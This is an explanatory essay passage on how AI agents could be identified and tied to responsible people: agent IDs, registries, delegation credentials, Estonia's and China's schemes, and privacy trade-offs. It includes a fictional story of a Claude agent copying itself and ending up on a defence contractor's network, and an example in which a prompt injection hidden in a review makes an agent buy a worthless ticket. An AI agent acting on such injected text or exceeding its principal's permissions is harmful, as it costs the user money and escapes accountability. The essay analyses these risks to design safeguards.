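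The person or site receiving an ID can use its digital signature to check which company issued it and that nobody has changed it since. Checking that the ID belongs to the agent presenting it is harder, because someone could copy a well-behaved agent's ID and attach it to another agent. To prevent this, the issuer has to bind the ID cryptographically to the particular messages that the agent instance sends. Web Bot Auth could help, since it lets an agent sign extra headers and an operator could put an instance's ID in one of them.

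A genuine ID can still contain false or outdated information. Chan and colleagues point out that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. They suggest regular audits, which would add to the cost of the scheme.

Chan and colleagues consider IDs most warranted for agents that can have a large effect on the world. Their main examples are agents that make large financial transactions or contact people through telephone, messaging or crowdwork services. They don't think every agent needs an ID. A payment service might limit how often an agent without one can make transactions, but they think such agents should still have access. Otherwise people who run agents on their own computers, with no company to issue an ID, could be locked out. One possible remedy is an automated issuing service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates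 they need for encrypted connections.

### What gets the number

Chan and colleagues' comparison with aircraft holds only partly. An aircraft can keep its tail number for decades because it remains a single physical object, whereas an AI agent can copy itself, divide a task among the copies, combine their results and then disappear. Chan and colleagues suggest rules for some of these cases.

| What happens | What ID to issue |
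|---|---|
| A user reloads a saved session | Keep the original ID, or issue a new one linked to it |
| A user asks for a second version of an answer and continues the conversation from both versions | Give each branch its own ID, linked to the original |
| A user combines several instances into one larger system | Give the combined system a new ID, which can link to the IDs of its parts |
| A user trains the system further on their own data | Issue a new system code, linked to the old one |

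The rules depend on the company seeing what has happened. A user who pastes the text of an old session into a new one breaks the link between them. A user can also write software that combines answers from two companies' agents, and neither company will know that the combined system exists.

*How to Count AIs* illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. Claude offers to speed up a user's home internet, and the user accepts. Claude creates seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service based on GPT-7. Meanwhile, small Qwen agents test the router and look for nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. An agent calling itself a version of Claude approved one of the routes, but nobody will claim that agent, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

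Arbel, Goldstein and Salib ask how many AI actors there are in this story. The original Claude and its copies could count as one actor because they started out identical, or as eighteen because each has its own task and memory. The GPT-7 agents could be separate actors, or they may have worked so closely with the Claudes that the whole group should count as one.

The right count depends on its purpose. Thin identity, the link from an AI's actions to a human principal, doesn't always require a count. If one person is responsible for all eighteen Claudes, an investigator can find that person without deciding how many agents there were. But some agents in the story may have been working for somebody else, so the investigator still has to separate one principal's agents from another's.

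Thick identity requires telling agents apart as lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law will need this because agents make many decisions that no human reviews. They want courts to be able to penalise an agent directly, for example by confiscating its funds or withdrawing its permissions. They argue that this deters misbehaviour only if the penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved.

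An instance ID doesn't provide thick identity. Seventeen copies with seventeen IDs may all be pursuing the same goal, so penalising one might change very little. A single instance may also keep its ID after a prompt injection has completely changed its goal. Thin identity is usually enough for a court to identify which human should pay compensation. Thick identity matters more if an AI can respond to penalties imposed on it, which is a much more contested idea.

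One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that identifiable humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it had the A-corp's digital certificate, so anyone harmed could trace the action to the owners. This would provide thin identity for actions taken with a certificate, but not for agents that act without one.

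For thick identity, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib rely on incentives. The AIs managing an A-corp would need its money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with coherent goals, and the law could penalise an A-corp without counting the AIs inside it. This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, and it assumes that AIs can judge each other's goals well enough to keep out those with different goals.

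### Registries

Instead of numbering every copy of an agent, a registry can list something that lasts longer, such as the service that runs the agents. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a standard file, or "card", for this purpose, in which an operator gives its agent's identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and public keys. A registry can then be as simple as a list of web addresses, and a site that uses the list fetches each agent's keys from the operator's own domain.

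A site can check that an agent's card comes from the domain it names and that the registry's keeper has listed that domain, but it can't tell from the card whether the stated purpose is true, because the operator wrote it. An operator might describe its agent as a shopping assistant while using it to copy competitors' prices.

A registry that accepts everyone is little more than a convenient directory. If its keeper checks company records, investigates complaints and removes operators who break the rules, an entry gives a site much better evidence that someone will answer for the agent. Estonia's and China's systems go further by tying agents to a responsible person.

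### What agents on the market do

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed survey of current practice, examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default, to users or third parties, that it is an AI. Companies that sell agent-building tools to businesses generally leave disclosure to their customers. Only three of the 30 support watermarks, which are hidden marks showing that AI produced an image or other media.

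Only seven of the 30 agents had published stable names and IP addresses that a site could check. Six used names resembling the Chrome browser's, together with home or local IP addresses, so their requests looked like those of a person browsing the web. One agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers. They didn't test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 agents may disclose that they are AIs even if their developers haven't documented it. All the developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four made substantive comments.

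In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) report a later test of AI agents, which they ran between January and May on websites built for the purpose. ChatGPT Agent identified itself in its signature headers, which they list among the signals that set it apart from the other tools they tested.

More companies have started signing requests since the index appeared. According to CHEQ, a security vendor, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs requests from its bots and agents so that they qualify for higher rate limits. Google followed in June, although CHEQ mentions only Google's bots and crawlers.

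Meta's agent, Muse, is probably the most important case because of its size. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* that Muse sent most of the AI agent requests Human Security recorded over a month. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October without announcing it. The security firm DataDome noticed the change and found signatures on only a few requests.

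There doesn't seem to be a published figure for the share of agent traffic that is signed. But if Muse sends most agent requests and few of Muse's requests have signatures, most agent requests were probably unsigned in the autumn of 2026. This inference is rough because it combines two firms' observations of different websites, and Meta may have expanded its test since. Southern also reports that most of the agent requests Human Security saw went to product and search pages rather than checkouts. Payments, where Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted, were therefore at most a minority of this traffic.

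## How an agent is tied to a responsible person

A delegation credential links an agent to the person it acts for. It is a signed statement that the agent may do specified things for that person, called the principal, until the statement expires or the principal revokes it. This link is needed because a personhood credential doesn't identify the software that is acting, and an agent identifier may not identify the person it is acting for.

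South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, drew on both earlier proposals, which some of them had helped write. They want a website to be able to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that this person has permitted what the agent is trying to do.

Much of the technology for this already exists. When you let an app read your online calendar, the calendar service gives the app a token that grants access only to the calendar, usually through a protocol called OAuth 2.0, so the app never needs your password. A related protocol, OpenID Connect, lets people log in to one site with an account from another. South and colleagues extend both protocols with credentials for agents, and they think the result needn't differ much from the calendar example. But an agent decides its own next step, unlike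 a calendar app that does the same few things every day, so its limits need to be set more carefully.

### A flight with a spending limit

Suppose Ines wants an agent to book her a flight to Lisbon. She could paste her card number into the chat and tell the agent to spend no more than €400. South and colleagues advise against this, because the limit then depends on the model following its instructions, and the model may make a mistake or be manipulated by a prompt injection. The booking site has no record of the limit, so it would accept an order for €900.

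A delegation credential lets the booking site enforce the limit. With made-up details, the process could go like this:

1. Ines proves her identity to an issuer that the booking site trusts.
2. She signs a statement that the agent with a particular public key may buy one flight to Lisbon on this site, for at most €400, before midnight on Friday.
3. The agent finds a flight for €340. It sends the site the order and the credential, and signs the order with its own key. Without that signature, anyone who had copied the credential could use it.
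4. The site checks both signatures, the expiry time, the price, and whether Ines has revoked the credential. It then charges the card that it already has on file for her, so the agent never handles the card number.
5. If Ines changes her mind, she revokes the credential and the site refuses the agent's next order. Revocation doesn't cancel a ticket that the agent has already bought.

Accountability depends heavily on the first step. South and colleagues would accept an email account, a stronger digital identity, or an account that Ines's employer manages. An email account that took a minute to open is a weak link to a person, however good the cryptography in the other steps. Ines could also use a personhood credential, which would hide her name from the site.

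The fourth step depends on the site. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' permissions, notes that records of identity and delegation support a decision, but the services have to enforce the limits. If the booking site doesn't compare the price with her limit, Ines's agent can overspend, though she would have a signed record showing that the site accepted an order she hadn't permitted.

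A delegation credential can also list what an agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to use everything a doctor can, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had listed the agent's limitations, the portal could have prompted a human to watch the video.

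South and colleagues see delegation as a way to let useful agents into online spaces meant for people. A social network that checks its users' ages or identities may shut out all agents, even one that only looks up a user's friends to help draft an email. With delegation credentials, the network could admit agents that act for verified users and keep out the rest.

### Adding up what an agent spends

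A booking site can easily check a limit on a single purchase, but a limit on total spending is harder to check. Suppose Ines lets her agent use any travel site, with a limit of €400 per purchase and €600 overall. The agent orders a €350 flight from one site and, at the same moment, a €350 hotel room from another. Each order is below €400 and neither site has a record of the other order, so Ines pays €700.

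Somebody therefore has to keep a running total. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that compares each transaction with both kinds of limit and sets aside the amount before issuing a credential that works only once. Let S be what Ines's agent has already spent, R what it has reserved for orders in progress, and p the price of a new order. The order can go ahead only if:

p ≤ 400 and S + R + p ≤ 600

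When the agent orders the flight, S and R are both zero, so the order passes and R becomes 350. The hotel room would bring the total to 700, so that order fails, even though the payment for the flight hasn't gone through yet. The check and the reservation have to happen as a single step, because otherwise both orders could be checked against the old total of zero and pass. The drawbacks are that whoever keeps the total learns about every purchase, and the agent can't buy anything while the counter is offline.

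Payment and technology companies have started to build parts of this. According to *Provable Authority*, users of Google's Agent Payments Protocol authorise a transaction through a signed "mandate" that includes a hash of the transaction's contents. A mandate for a €340 flight therefore doesn't work for a different order. Someone could still try to use the same mandate twice, and researchers have since proposed an addition that makes each one single-use. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the narrower purpose of authenticating agents to merchants.

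### When one agent delegates to another

Ines's booking agent might ask a specialist hotel agent to find her a room, and give it its own credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes cryptographic methods that stop an agent from passing on more authority than it has. If the booking agent gives the hotel agent a limit of €150, the hotel agent can give another agent a limit of at most €150. But these methods restrict each credential separately, so the booking agent could still give five hotel agents €150 each and exceed Ines's total limit, unless the spending of all five is checked against one running total.

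Combining permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous. An agent may need to read Ines's passport details and to send messages, but she wouldn't want it to send those details to a stranger. One system in the survey, Bounded Agents, keeps a history of the session so it can reject forbidden combinations of actions.

Revoking a permission may not end an agent's access if someone else has granted the same permission. Suppose Ines and her employer have separately allowed her booking agent to use the same hotel agent. If Ines withdraws her permission, a system called VERA removes only her link, so the booking agent can still use the hotel agent under the employer's permission. That is sensible for the employer, but Ines might reasonably have expected her revocation to end the booking agent's access.

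The agents also need to check each other. In an example from South and colleagues, a hospital's agent sends treatment details to an insurer's agent, which decides whether the policy covers the treatment. An impostor could pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent claims. Even after confirming that it is dealing with the hospital's agent, the insurer still has to decide whether to accept each claim. SAGA, another system in the survey, separates these decisions, so permission to make contact doesn't authorise the requests that follow.

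### Who can find the person behind the agent

A site may not need to know who Ines is to sell her a ticket, but if her agent does serious harm, somebody will want to trace the agent to her. World, Estonia and China have approached this differently.

| System | What a service can learn | Who can find the person |
|---|---|---|
| World's proofs for agents | Some unique human is behind the agent | Nobody, from the proof alone |
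| Estonia's proposed agent code | The agent is acting for a person | Authorities, using a shared register |
| China's national layer | A verified person or organisation is behind the agent | A legal authority that compels two agencies |

World's proofs for agents extend the World ID of the person who delegates to them. A site can tell that an agent acts for a unique human, but it can't tell who that person is. If it can also recognise when several agents belong to the same person, it can limit them to one free trial in total, or block them all if one misbehaves.

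Someone the agent has cheated out of money would have to find the person behind it some other way, perhaps by tracing the payment. Proof that somebody is behind an agent also doesn't show what that person allowed it to do.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia wants to record the link in a government register. In June 2026 the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) announced "AI ID codes" for agents acting on behalf of people, companies and organisations. As described, the codes would be close to delegation credentials, since a principal could restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or spending up to a certain amount. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Kristen Michal, called the new ID "an AI personal identification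 code".

The first draft of Estonia's plan would have let both people and companies register agents, with several agents per person. By October, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the government had narrowed this to one agent per individual, excluding companies for now, and said it would see how the system worked before going further. Each registered agent would get a code linking it to a person in a shared register, where authorities could check on whose behalf it was acting.

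The government allowed only 12 days for comments on the bill, and practitioners, state bodies and lawyers all criticised it, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in Деловые ведомости, an Estonian business newspaper published in Russian. By the deadline, the State Chancellery had approved the draft, but no ministry had.

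The most detailed objections that Daily Baltic reports came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft contradictory, incomplete and poorly prepared, and warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous. Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, said that registering an agent doesn't make it secure, and that the agent would also need a means of authentication and signing about as strong as an Estonian ID card. Ansper warned that overall security could fall if people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection.

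Ansper's objection seems right, because other software could quote a registered agent's code, just as it could copy an agent's ID.

 

The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but wouldn't give agents identities of their own. That is a more modest aim than the one in June. Vahtras had also argued for regulation by citing people who give agents their credit card details to buy flights. An enforceable spending limit would reduce that risk, but a code in a register wouldn't do much about it.

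Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI* that on 12 November the cabinet approved a bill to amend the Public Information Act so that people can register an agent code. Parliament still has to pass the bill. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the stated aims include making agents' actions safe, controllable and traceable to a specific person. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt.

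The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a separate €1 million project, running until April 2028, that covers how a public service would check an agent's authority. Estonia already uses a system called Pääsuke to manage and check who may represent whom in connected services, and the project will examine how far such tools can serve agents. It distinguishes between retrieving information, taking an action, and obtaining a person's approval or signature. For example, an agent with permission to look up Ines's building records shouldn't automatically be able to apply for a permit in her name. Even if she lets it apply, she may still have to sign the application herself.

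### China's split record

China's national identity layer for agents also connects each registered agent to a verified principal, but it divides the record between two agencies, an arrangement that He and colleagues call "split-knowledge binding". They work for the State Information Center, which holds the link between people and agents; the China Internet Network Information Center, which issues the agents' addresses; the China Organization Data Service, which verifies companies; and Red Date Technology, a Hong Kong firm. Their paper predates the public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, so it describes a design and internal testing and has no data from public use.

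Suppose Chen runs a trading agent on a home computer and wants to register it.

1. Chen opens the State Information Center's app, which redirects to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. The ministry verifies Chen's identity, including with a face check.
2. The ministry sends the Center a reference code and confirms that Chen is a real person, but doesn't send a name. Other organisations that use the ministry's service get different codes for Chen.
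3. Chen installs the Center's connector software. The agent generates a pair of keys, and the Center records the public key with Chen's reference code. It then issues a credential showing that a verified principal is behind the agent.
4. When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it presents a new proof based on this credential. The service checks the proof and keeps a record of it.

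If the agent defrauds a supplier, a legal authority can take the agent's identifier from the supplier's records and order the Center to hand over the matching reference code. It can then order the ministry to reveal whose code it is. Only the authority learns that the agent is Chen's, because the Center never learns Chen's name and the ministry never learns which agent was involved.

The split protects Chen against companies and thieves. The Center's database lists agents but no names, and the ministry holds the names but no record of the agents, so someone who stole either database alone could not tell which agents were Chen's. The supplier can't leak or sell Chen's name because it never had it.

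Protection against the state is much weaker. He et al. describe the split as "institutional rather than cryptographic". Each agency is supposed to refuse a request that lacks a valid legal basis, but the technology doesn't enforce this. Both agencies belong to the same state, and an authority that can compel both can identify anyone in the system. The design doesn't notify people who are identified this way.

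He and colleagues argue that two separate demands at least leave two paper trails. However, they acknowledge that no oversight body can currently combine the agencies' logs to reconstruct a whole trace, because a body that could would hold both halves of the record. The logs are therefore a rather limited check on abuse.

A cryptographic split would divide the ability to trace among several parties, so that no one could identify Chen unless enough of them cooperated. He et al. concede that this would resist abuse better, but say they didn't use it because it would have meant re-engineering the ministry's identity service. They add that the state would probably appoint the parties anyway. That is a fair point, but the split would still require enough of the officials to take part, which is harder to bypass than a policy.

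The record is also less precise about agents than about people. Chen goes through the identity check only once and can then link more agents. The Center can see that all of them belong to the same unnamed person. If one of these agents creates sub-agents that use the same connector, they share its keys, so a signature can't show which of them acted. This doesn't prevent an authority from finding Chen, but it makes it harder to work out what went wrong.

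Chen can revoke an agent's credential, and the revocation takes effect the next time a service checks the credential. Services that don't require accountability may accept the agent without one. When He and colleagues wrote, no law required anyone to register an agent through the system, so the pressure to register depended on how many services required it.

### What the link doesn't show

None of these links shows that the principal wanted the agent to do what it did. Suppose somebody hides a prompt injection in a travel review that gets Ines's agent to buy a worthless €390 ticket from a dishonest seller on the booking site. The site's checks all pass because the price is below her limit, the credential is still valid, and the agent's signature is genuine. The record leads to Ines, even though she is the victim.

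A genuine signature doesn't prove that the principal's own agent acted, because an attacker may have taken over the computer that holds the agent's key. He and colleagues say their system takes some precautions against this when a person registers an agent, but they treat the security of the person's device as outside its scope.

The principal may also not have understood what they permitted. Most people won't want to write access rules, so South and colleagues propose translating ordinary language into rules that a computer can enforce and an auditor can inspect. If Ines asks for "something reasonable near the conference", software must translate that into dates, places and prices. If it gets them wrong and she signs without reading closely, every later check will enforce a rule she didn't intend.

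He and colleagues call the moment when a person links an agent "the point at which accountability is knowingly accepted", and add that a person who never links an agent isn't responsible for it. Both statements go too far. Someone who links an agent to compare electricity prices hasn't knowingly accepted responsibility for everything it might do after an attack. And a fraudster who deliberately leaves an agent unregistered is still responsible for the fraud, even though the system can't trace it.

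A link also does not show that the principal could have prevented the harm. An agent can place an order in seconds, and revocation only prevents later orders. If a flaw in the model caused the harm, the link still identifies the customer, even though the company that built the model may have been the only party able to fix it.

Requiring Ines to approve each order would give better evidence of what she wanted, because the record would show that she had seen the flight and its price. But it would remove much of the benefit of having an agent, and after enough requests she might start approving them without looking.

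## What each check reveals, and to whom

A record that helps a victim find the person behind an agent also gives somebody information about that person. The table compares who learns what from each check. It assumes that every connection is encrypted and that the personhood credential meets both requirements that Adler and colleagues set. It also assumes that the signed agent uses Web Bot Auth and runs on a company's servers, and that the registered agent follows the Chinese design and runs on its principal's own computer.

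| Who | Personhood credential | Signed agent | Registered agent | Agent with a delegation credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Sees the passport, iris or other evidence at enrolment, but not where the holder uses the credential | The operator issues its own key, and can see what all its customers' agents do | Knows which agents belong to the same unnamed person | Knows the principal, and sees every purchase if it also keeps the running total |
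| Verifier | Sees one pseudonym and can link everything done under it | Sees the operator's name, but can't tell customers apart by the signature | Sees the agent's identifier and can link all the calls that carry it | Sees the principal's account or pseudonym, the agent's key, and what the principal has allowed |
| Other services | Can't match their pseudonyms | Can tell that the same operator visited, but not the same customer | Can match the identifier and combine their records | Can combine their records if the agent uses the same key everywhere |
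| The state | Can demand records from the issuer and the sites, but needs the holder's secret to connect them | Can demand the operator's customer records | Can get the principal's name by compelling two agencies | Can demand the signed record of who allowed what |
| Eavesdropper | Sees which site the holder's phone contacts, and when | Sees the operator's servers contact the site, but not for which customer | Sees the principal's own connection contact the site | Depends on where the agent runs |

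The personhood credential gives services the least information to compare about a user. A signed agent also hides its user fairly well from websites, because all the operator's customers share one signature, but the operator can monitor all of them. Businesses dealing with a registered agent don't learn the principal's name, but they all see the same identifier.

A delegation credential can reveal how much a user is prepared to pay, which the other designs don't. If Ines's credential states a limit of €400, the booking site can see that limit before it quotes a price. Her agent could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a €340 fare is within the limit, without revealing the limit.

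He and colleagues argue that the right design depends on whether companies or the state pose the greater danger to a principal. If companies do, they favour a system like their own, in which the state holds the name and no company can see it. If the state does, they favour one in which users hold their own credentials and decide each time what to disclose, as with the European Union's digital wallet. They add that nobody should deploy their design where courts can't restrain the tracing authority, but they decline to say whether China meets that condition, which is the most important question about their system.

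### What the cryptography doesn't hide

Zero-knowledge proofs protect what a holder presents after enrolment, but not what the issuer sees during enrolment. DiResta points out that people can't change their fingerprints if someone steals the data. World's Orb deletes its images, but holders still have to trust that the scanner in front of them works as described. Systems that don't use scanners can also expose applicants. Ide and Sharma (2025), in *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust*, reviewed existing identity systems and found that Proof of Humanity, which is based on vouching, required a video from each applicant and published the videos with faces clearly visible.

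Devices and behaviour can also help identify a person. Two sites that can't match Ruth's pseudonyms may still record the same IP address for both. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, notes in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025; "ZK" stands for zero-knowledge) that 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person in the world, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. A fact true of one person in a thousand supplies about 10 bits, so four unrelated facts like this are enough. Choice of words, posting times and favourite topics can all contribute, and AI makes the matching easier. Buterin has published anonymously by writing in another language and having an AI model on his own computer translate the text into English.

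A holder's activity can also leak if somebody forces them to reveal their secret. With Ruth's secret, an official could compute her pseudonyms for the review site and the petition site and look up what she did on both. Buterin thinks this is a realistic threat, because the US government has begun to require visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and an employer could make a similar demand of its staff. As a partial defence, the phone and the site can compute each pseudonym together, so that Ruth can't prove which one is hers without the site's help. But the site's operator then has to be available whenever someone logs in, and a government might be able to compel the operator as well.

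The demands can also grow over time. DiResta cites the US Social Security number, which began in 1936 to keep records of one programme's payments. The card was labelled as not for identification. Federal agencies had to use the number in new systems from 1943, the tax authority adopted it in 1962, and banks had to collect it from 1970. He et al. acknowledge that use of their tracing system could similarly expand from serious crime to civil disputes and routine surveillance.

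### Buterin's case against one identity per person

Buterin's main objection is to the strict limit of one credential per person, so it would still apply if nobody leaked or extorted anything. Many people keep parts of their lives separate by having several accounts on the same site, such as an Instagram account for everyone and another for close friends. He estimates that an ordinary person can get about five Google accounts today. On a site that enforces the strict limit, Ruth can have only one account, and once she has used it under her own name, she can't post there under another.

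World ID can produce a different code for each action, so it could allow one person to have separate accounts. Buterin expects social media companies to choose a single lasting code per user, because that suits their business. His prediction is about companies' choices rather than a flaw in the cryptography, and it seems likely to hold because stopping people from opening second accounts is one of the main reasons to ask for the credential.

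Sites could limit accounts by charging for them instead. The forum Something Awful charged $10 for an account, which users lost if they were banned. Buterin thinks this works in many cases, but not for services meant to give something to everyone regardless of their ability to pay, and not for voting. A user with ten times the resources of another can buy ten times as many votes, and because she also has ten times as much at stake, each vote is worth ten times as much to her. Her votes benefit her 100 times as much in total, so she has far more reason to manipulate the result.

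By the same reasoning, N identities give their owner power in proportion to N², so Buterin proposes that they should cost N² as well. The price of the Nth identity is then:

N² − (N − 1)² = 2N − 1

If the first identity costs $1 and each further identity costs $2 more than the last, someone who wants five pays $25, which is affordable, but a manipulator who wants 1,000 pays $1 million. At a flat price of $1 each, 1,000 identities would cost $1,000.

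However, an issuer can only charge the right price for someone's thousandth identity if it knows they already have 999. A one-per-person system needs the same duplicate check, and the check could create a list of pseudonyms for someone to steal or demand. Buterin accepts that the ideal is hard to achieve, and he doesn't propose literally charging these prices.

Buterin thinks that several overlapping kinds of proof would come close. A person might have a passport credential, an iris credential and a credential from a community whose members vouch for each other. Most people can get some of these but not all, and each additional one tends to take more effort and bring less benefit. This limits large-scale abuse without setting a fixed number of identities per person. Buterin considers even a fixed limit of five risky, because anyone who wanted to expose a person would know to demand all five.

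IPTF's *Resilient plural identity* describes how one person could use identities from different sources for voting, for business and for posting under a pseudonym on a research forum. It also cites Human Passport, which combines many weak signals into a score to keep fake participants out of funding rounds. Separate identities protect privacy by keeping a person's activities apart, but a combined score may require somebody to see several of that person's accounts together.

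Buterin's solution also works only if no single kind of proof becomes universal. If nearly everyone had an iris credential, sites could require it, and people would be back to a single identity. He considers this the biggest risk from projects that try to enrol the whole world. He would prefer these projects to help start networks of people who vouch for each other, which have struggled to grow large on their own.

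Adler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2024 with a design that allows several issuers, each with its own limit. With three issuers, Ruth could review restaurants under her own name and keep two other accounts that nobody could link to her through the credentials, but she still couldn't run a thousand bots. Buterin's point about a fixed allowance would apply if everyone in a country automatically got the same three credentials. It is much weaker if people choose their issuers, because nobody else would know how many credentials Ruth has. But each additional credential also gives a banned user another way to return, so a site can't allow plenty of pseudonyms and still ban people reliably.

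Much of the disagreement is about what personhood credentials would replace. Adler and colleagues worry that institutions overwhelmed by bots will adopt systems that link people's legal names to everything they do online. Even a strict one-per-person credential protects privacy well compared with that, and Buterin agrees that it is much better than showing an identity document. But he worries that people would lose the freedom they have now. A site that already asks for a passport therefore has good reason to switch to the credential, while a forum that asks only for an email address would need a serious bot problem to justify it.

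### What a persistent agent identifier records

Labelling agents can reduce human privacy because a personal agent does things its user would otherwise have done. In one week, Ines's agent might order a prescription, book a marriage counsellor, enquire about a smaller flat and look for flights to Lisbon. If it gives all four businesses the same identifier, they can combine their records into an account of her week. With a personhood credential, each business would instead receive a different, unrelated pseudonym.

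He and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the Chinese system, where an agent's identifier is public and the same at every service. The combined record would name an agent rather than a person, but no identity system can prevent an agent's actions from revealing its principal. They point out that this happens when an agent books one household's appointments.

The damage is limited because services don't see the code that links Chen's agents. A business that works out who owns one agent therefore can't use the code to find the rest. The State Information Center does see the code and could build a joint profile of the agents, which a single legal order could connect to Chen's name. Giving each agent a separate code would prevent such a profile, but would make it harder to trace or revoke all of one person's agents.

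An agent could use a different identifier at each service, as Ruth's phone does. But it would then lose any reputation it had earned elsewhere, and other agents would have no fixed address for reaching it. The instance IDs that Chan and colleagues propose are another compromise, since each covers roughly one chat session. Persistent identifiers are much easier to justify for a company's customer service agent, whose work reveals little about any one person's private life, than for an agent that runs somebody's household.

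### How often an agent should sign

An agent's signatures can cover more or less of what it does. He et al. describe a range from no signatures to one per session, one per call, or one per message. Suppose Chen's agent connects to a hotel's website, searches for a room, asks whether the bathroom is wheelchair accessible, and makes a booking.

If the agent signs once per session, the hotel can prove that the agent connected, but not that it made the booking. If the agent signs each call, the hotel has separate evidence of the search and the booking. If it signs each message, the hotel can also prove that the agent asked about wheelchair access. A valid signature would make a leaked message harder for Chen to deny than an ordinary log entry, which the hotel could have made up.

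He and colleagues conclude that signing more often makes actions easier to trace but also easier to link. How long the agent keeps the same identifier matters at least as much. The hotel already knows that everything in one session belongs together, but it needs a repeated identifier to connect Monday's session with Friday's. If an agent signed every message but used a new key and identifier for each session, it would leave strong evidence of what happened in each session and much less evidence connecting the sessions. Tracing that evidence to a person would still require somebody to keep a protected record of whose keys they were.

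In the Chinese system, services that require accountability check a proof at every call. If they checked only once per session, a revoked agent could continue until the session ended. The stored proofs also give each service a history of which agents called it and when, and a court can demand that history. Before the launch, He and colleagues hadn't confirmed whether agents would also sign individual messages. For ordinary shopping, signing the order but not the browsing would probably be enough.

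### Limiting requests without identifying the sender

A site that only wants to limit requests may not need to know whether a human or an agent is sending them. It can ask for anonymous tokens, each valid for one request. An issuer might give 100 tokens a day to every account in good standing, using Chaum's design for single-use credentials. The site learns that an approved account made a request, but not which account, or whether a person or software was using it. The IETF published standards for tokens of this general kind, called Privacy Pass, in 2024.

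A visitor can also get one credential that works a fixed number of times. The method resembles the per-service pseudonym, but adds the date and a counter, i:

tag = hash(s, service name, date, i)

If the limit is 100, the visitor's software uses a different value of i, from 1 to 100, for each request. It sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that s belongs to a valid credential and that i is within the limit. The 101st request would have to repeat a tag, so the site would reject it. The first 100 tags look unrelated, so the site can't use them to tell which requests came from the same visitor.

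The limit is only as effective as the issuer's control over who gets a credential. If anyone can buy an account, someone with 1,000 accounts can send 100,000 requests a day. That may be fine for a site that mainly wants scrapers to pay for what they use, but it would ruin a vote. For people who can't pay, Buterin suggests that an application could give everyone with an identity a limited number of free transactions.

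If a visitor uses a token a second after getting it, the issuer and the site may be able to match the times, so collecting tokens in batches is safer. The same privacy means that if a visitor posts threats in three requests, the site has no pseudonym to block and nobody to pursue. Tokens therefore suit reading pages and searching, but not transactions that could leave someone with a claim for damages.

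### What people say they would accept

People's willingness to use personhood credentials seems to depend heavily on the purpose. In a November 2025 survey of Americans by DiResta and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than three quarters were willing to use them for financial or medical services, but only about a quarter for social media. DiResta's article, published before the full report, omits the sample size and exact questions, so the size of the gap is more informative than either figure. The gap is awkward for proponents because fake social media accounts are one of the main problems the credentials are supposed to solve.

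A British poll appears to show much more support. Public First's *The Inhuman Internet* (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,004 online adults between 2 and 7 January. It found that 72% would be comfortable with platforms "verifying their humanity to ensure all users are real humans", and 75% would prefer to interact only with verified real people. Tools for Humanity, which develops World ID, commissioned the poll. The reported wording includes the benefit of verification but not what users would have to hand over, and being comfortable with a check is a weaker commitment than saying one would use it. These differences, and the fact that the polls were held in different countries, could explain much of the contrast with the American survey.

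The same poll provides a little evidence about labels. Some 46% of respondents said they would be more likely to use services with a verified watermark showing whether AI or bots were present. The question covered what people want to know about others, not whether they would accept a persistent identifier on their own agents.

Ide and Sharma's interviews help explain the hesitation. In October 2024 they spoke to 23 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, and showed them a video about personhood credentials. The group was far from typical, with 61% aged 25 to 34, 87% holding at least a bachelor's degree and 65% having a background in technology. Even so, several didn't trust guarantees they couldn't check. One participant, who had heard of World ID, preferred email or other traditional verification because "I know what they are keeping." Another worried that a small group of issuers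 would gain power they could later abuse.

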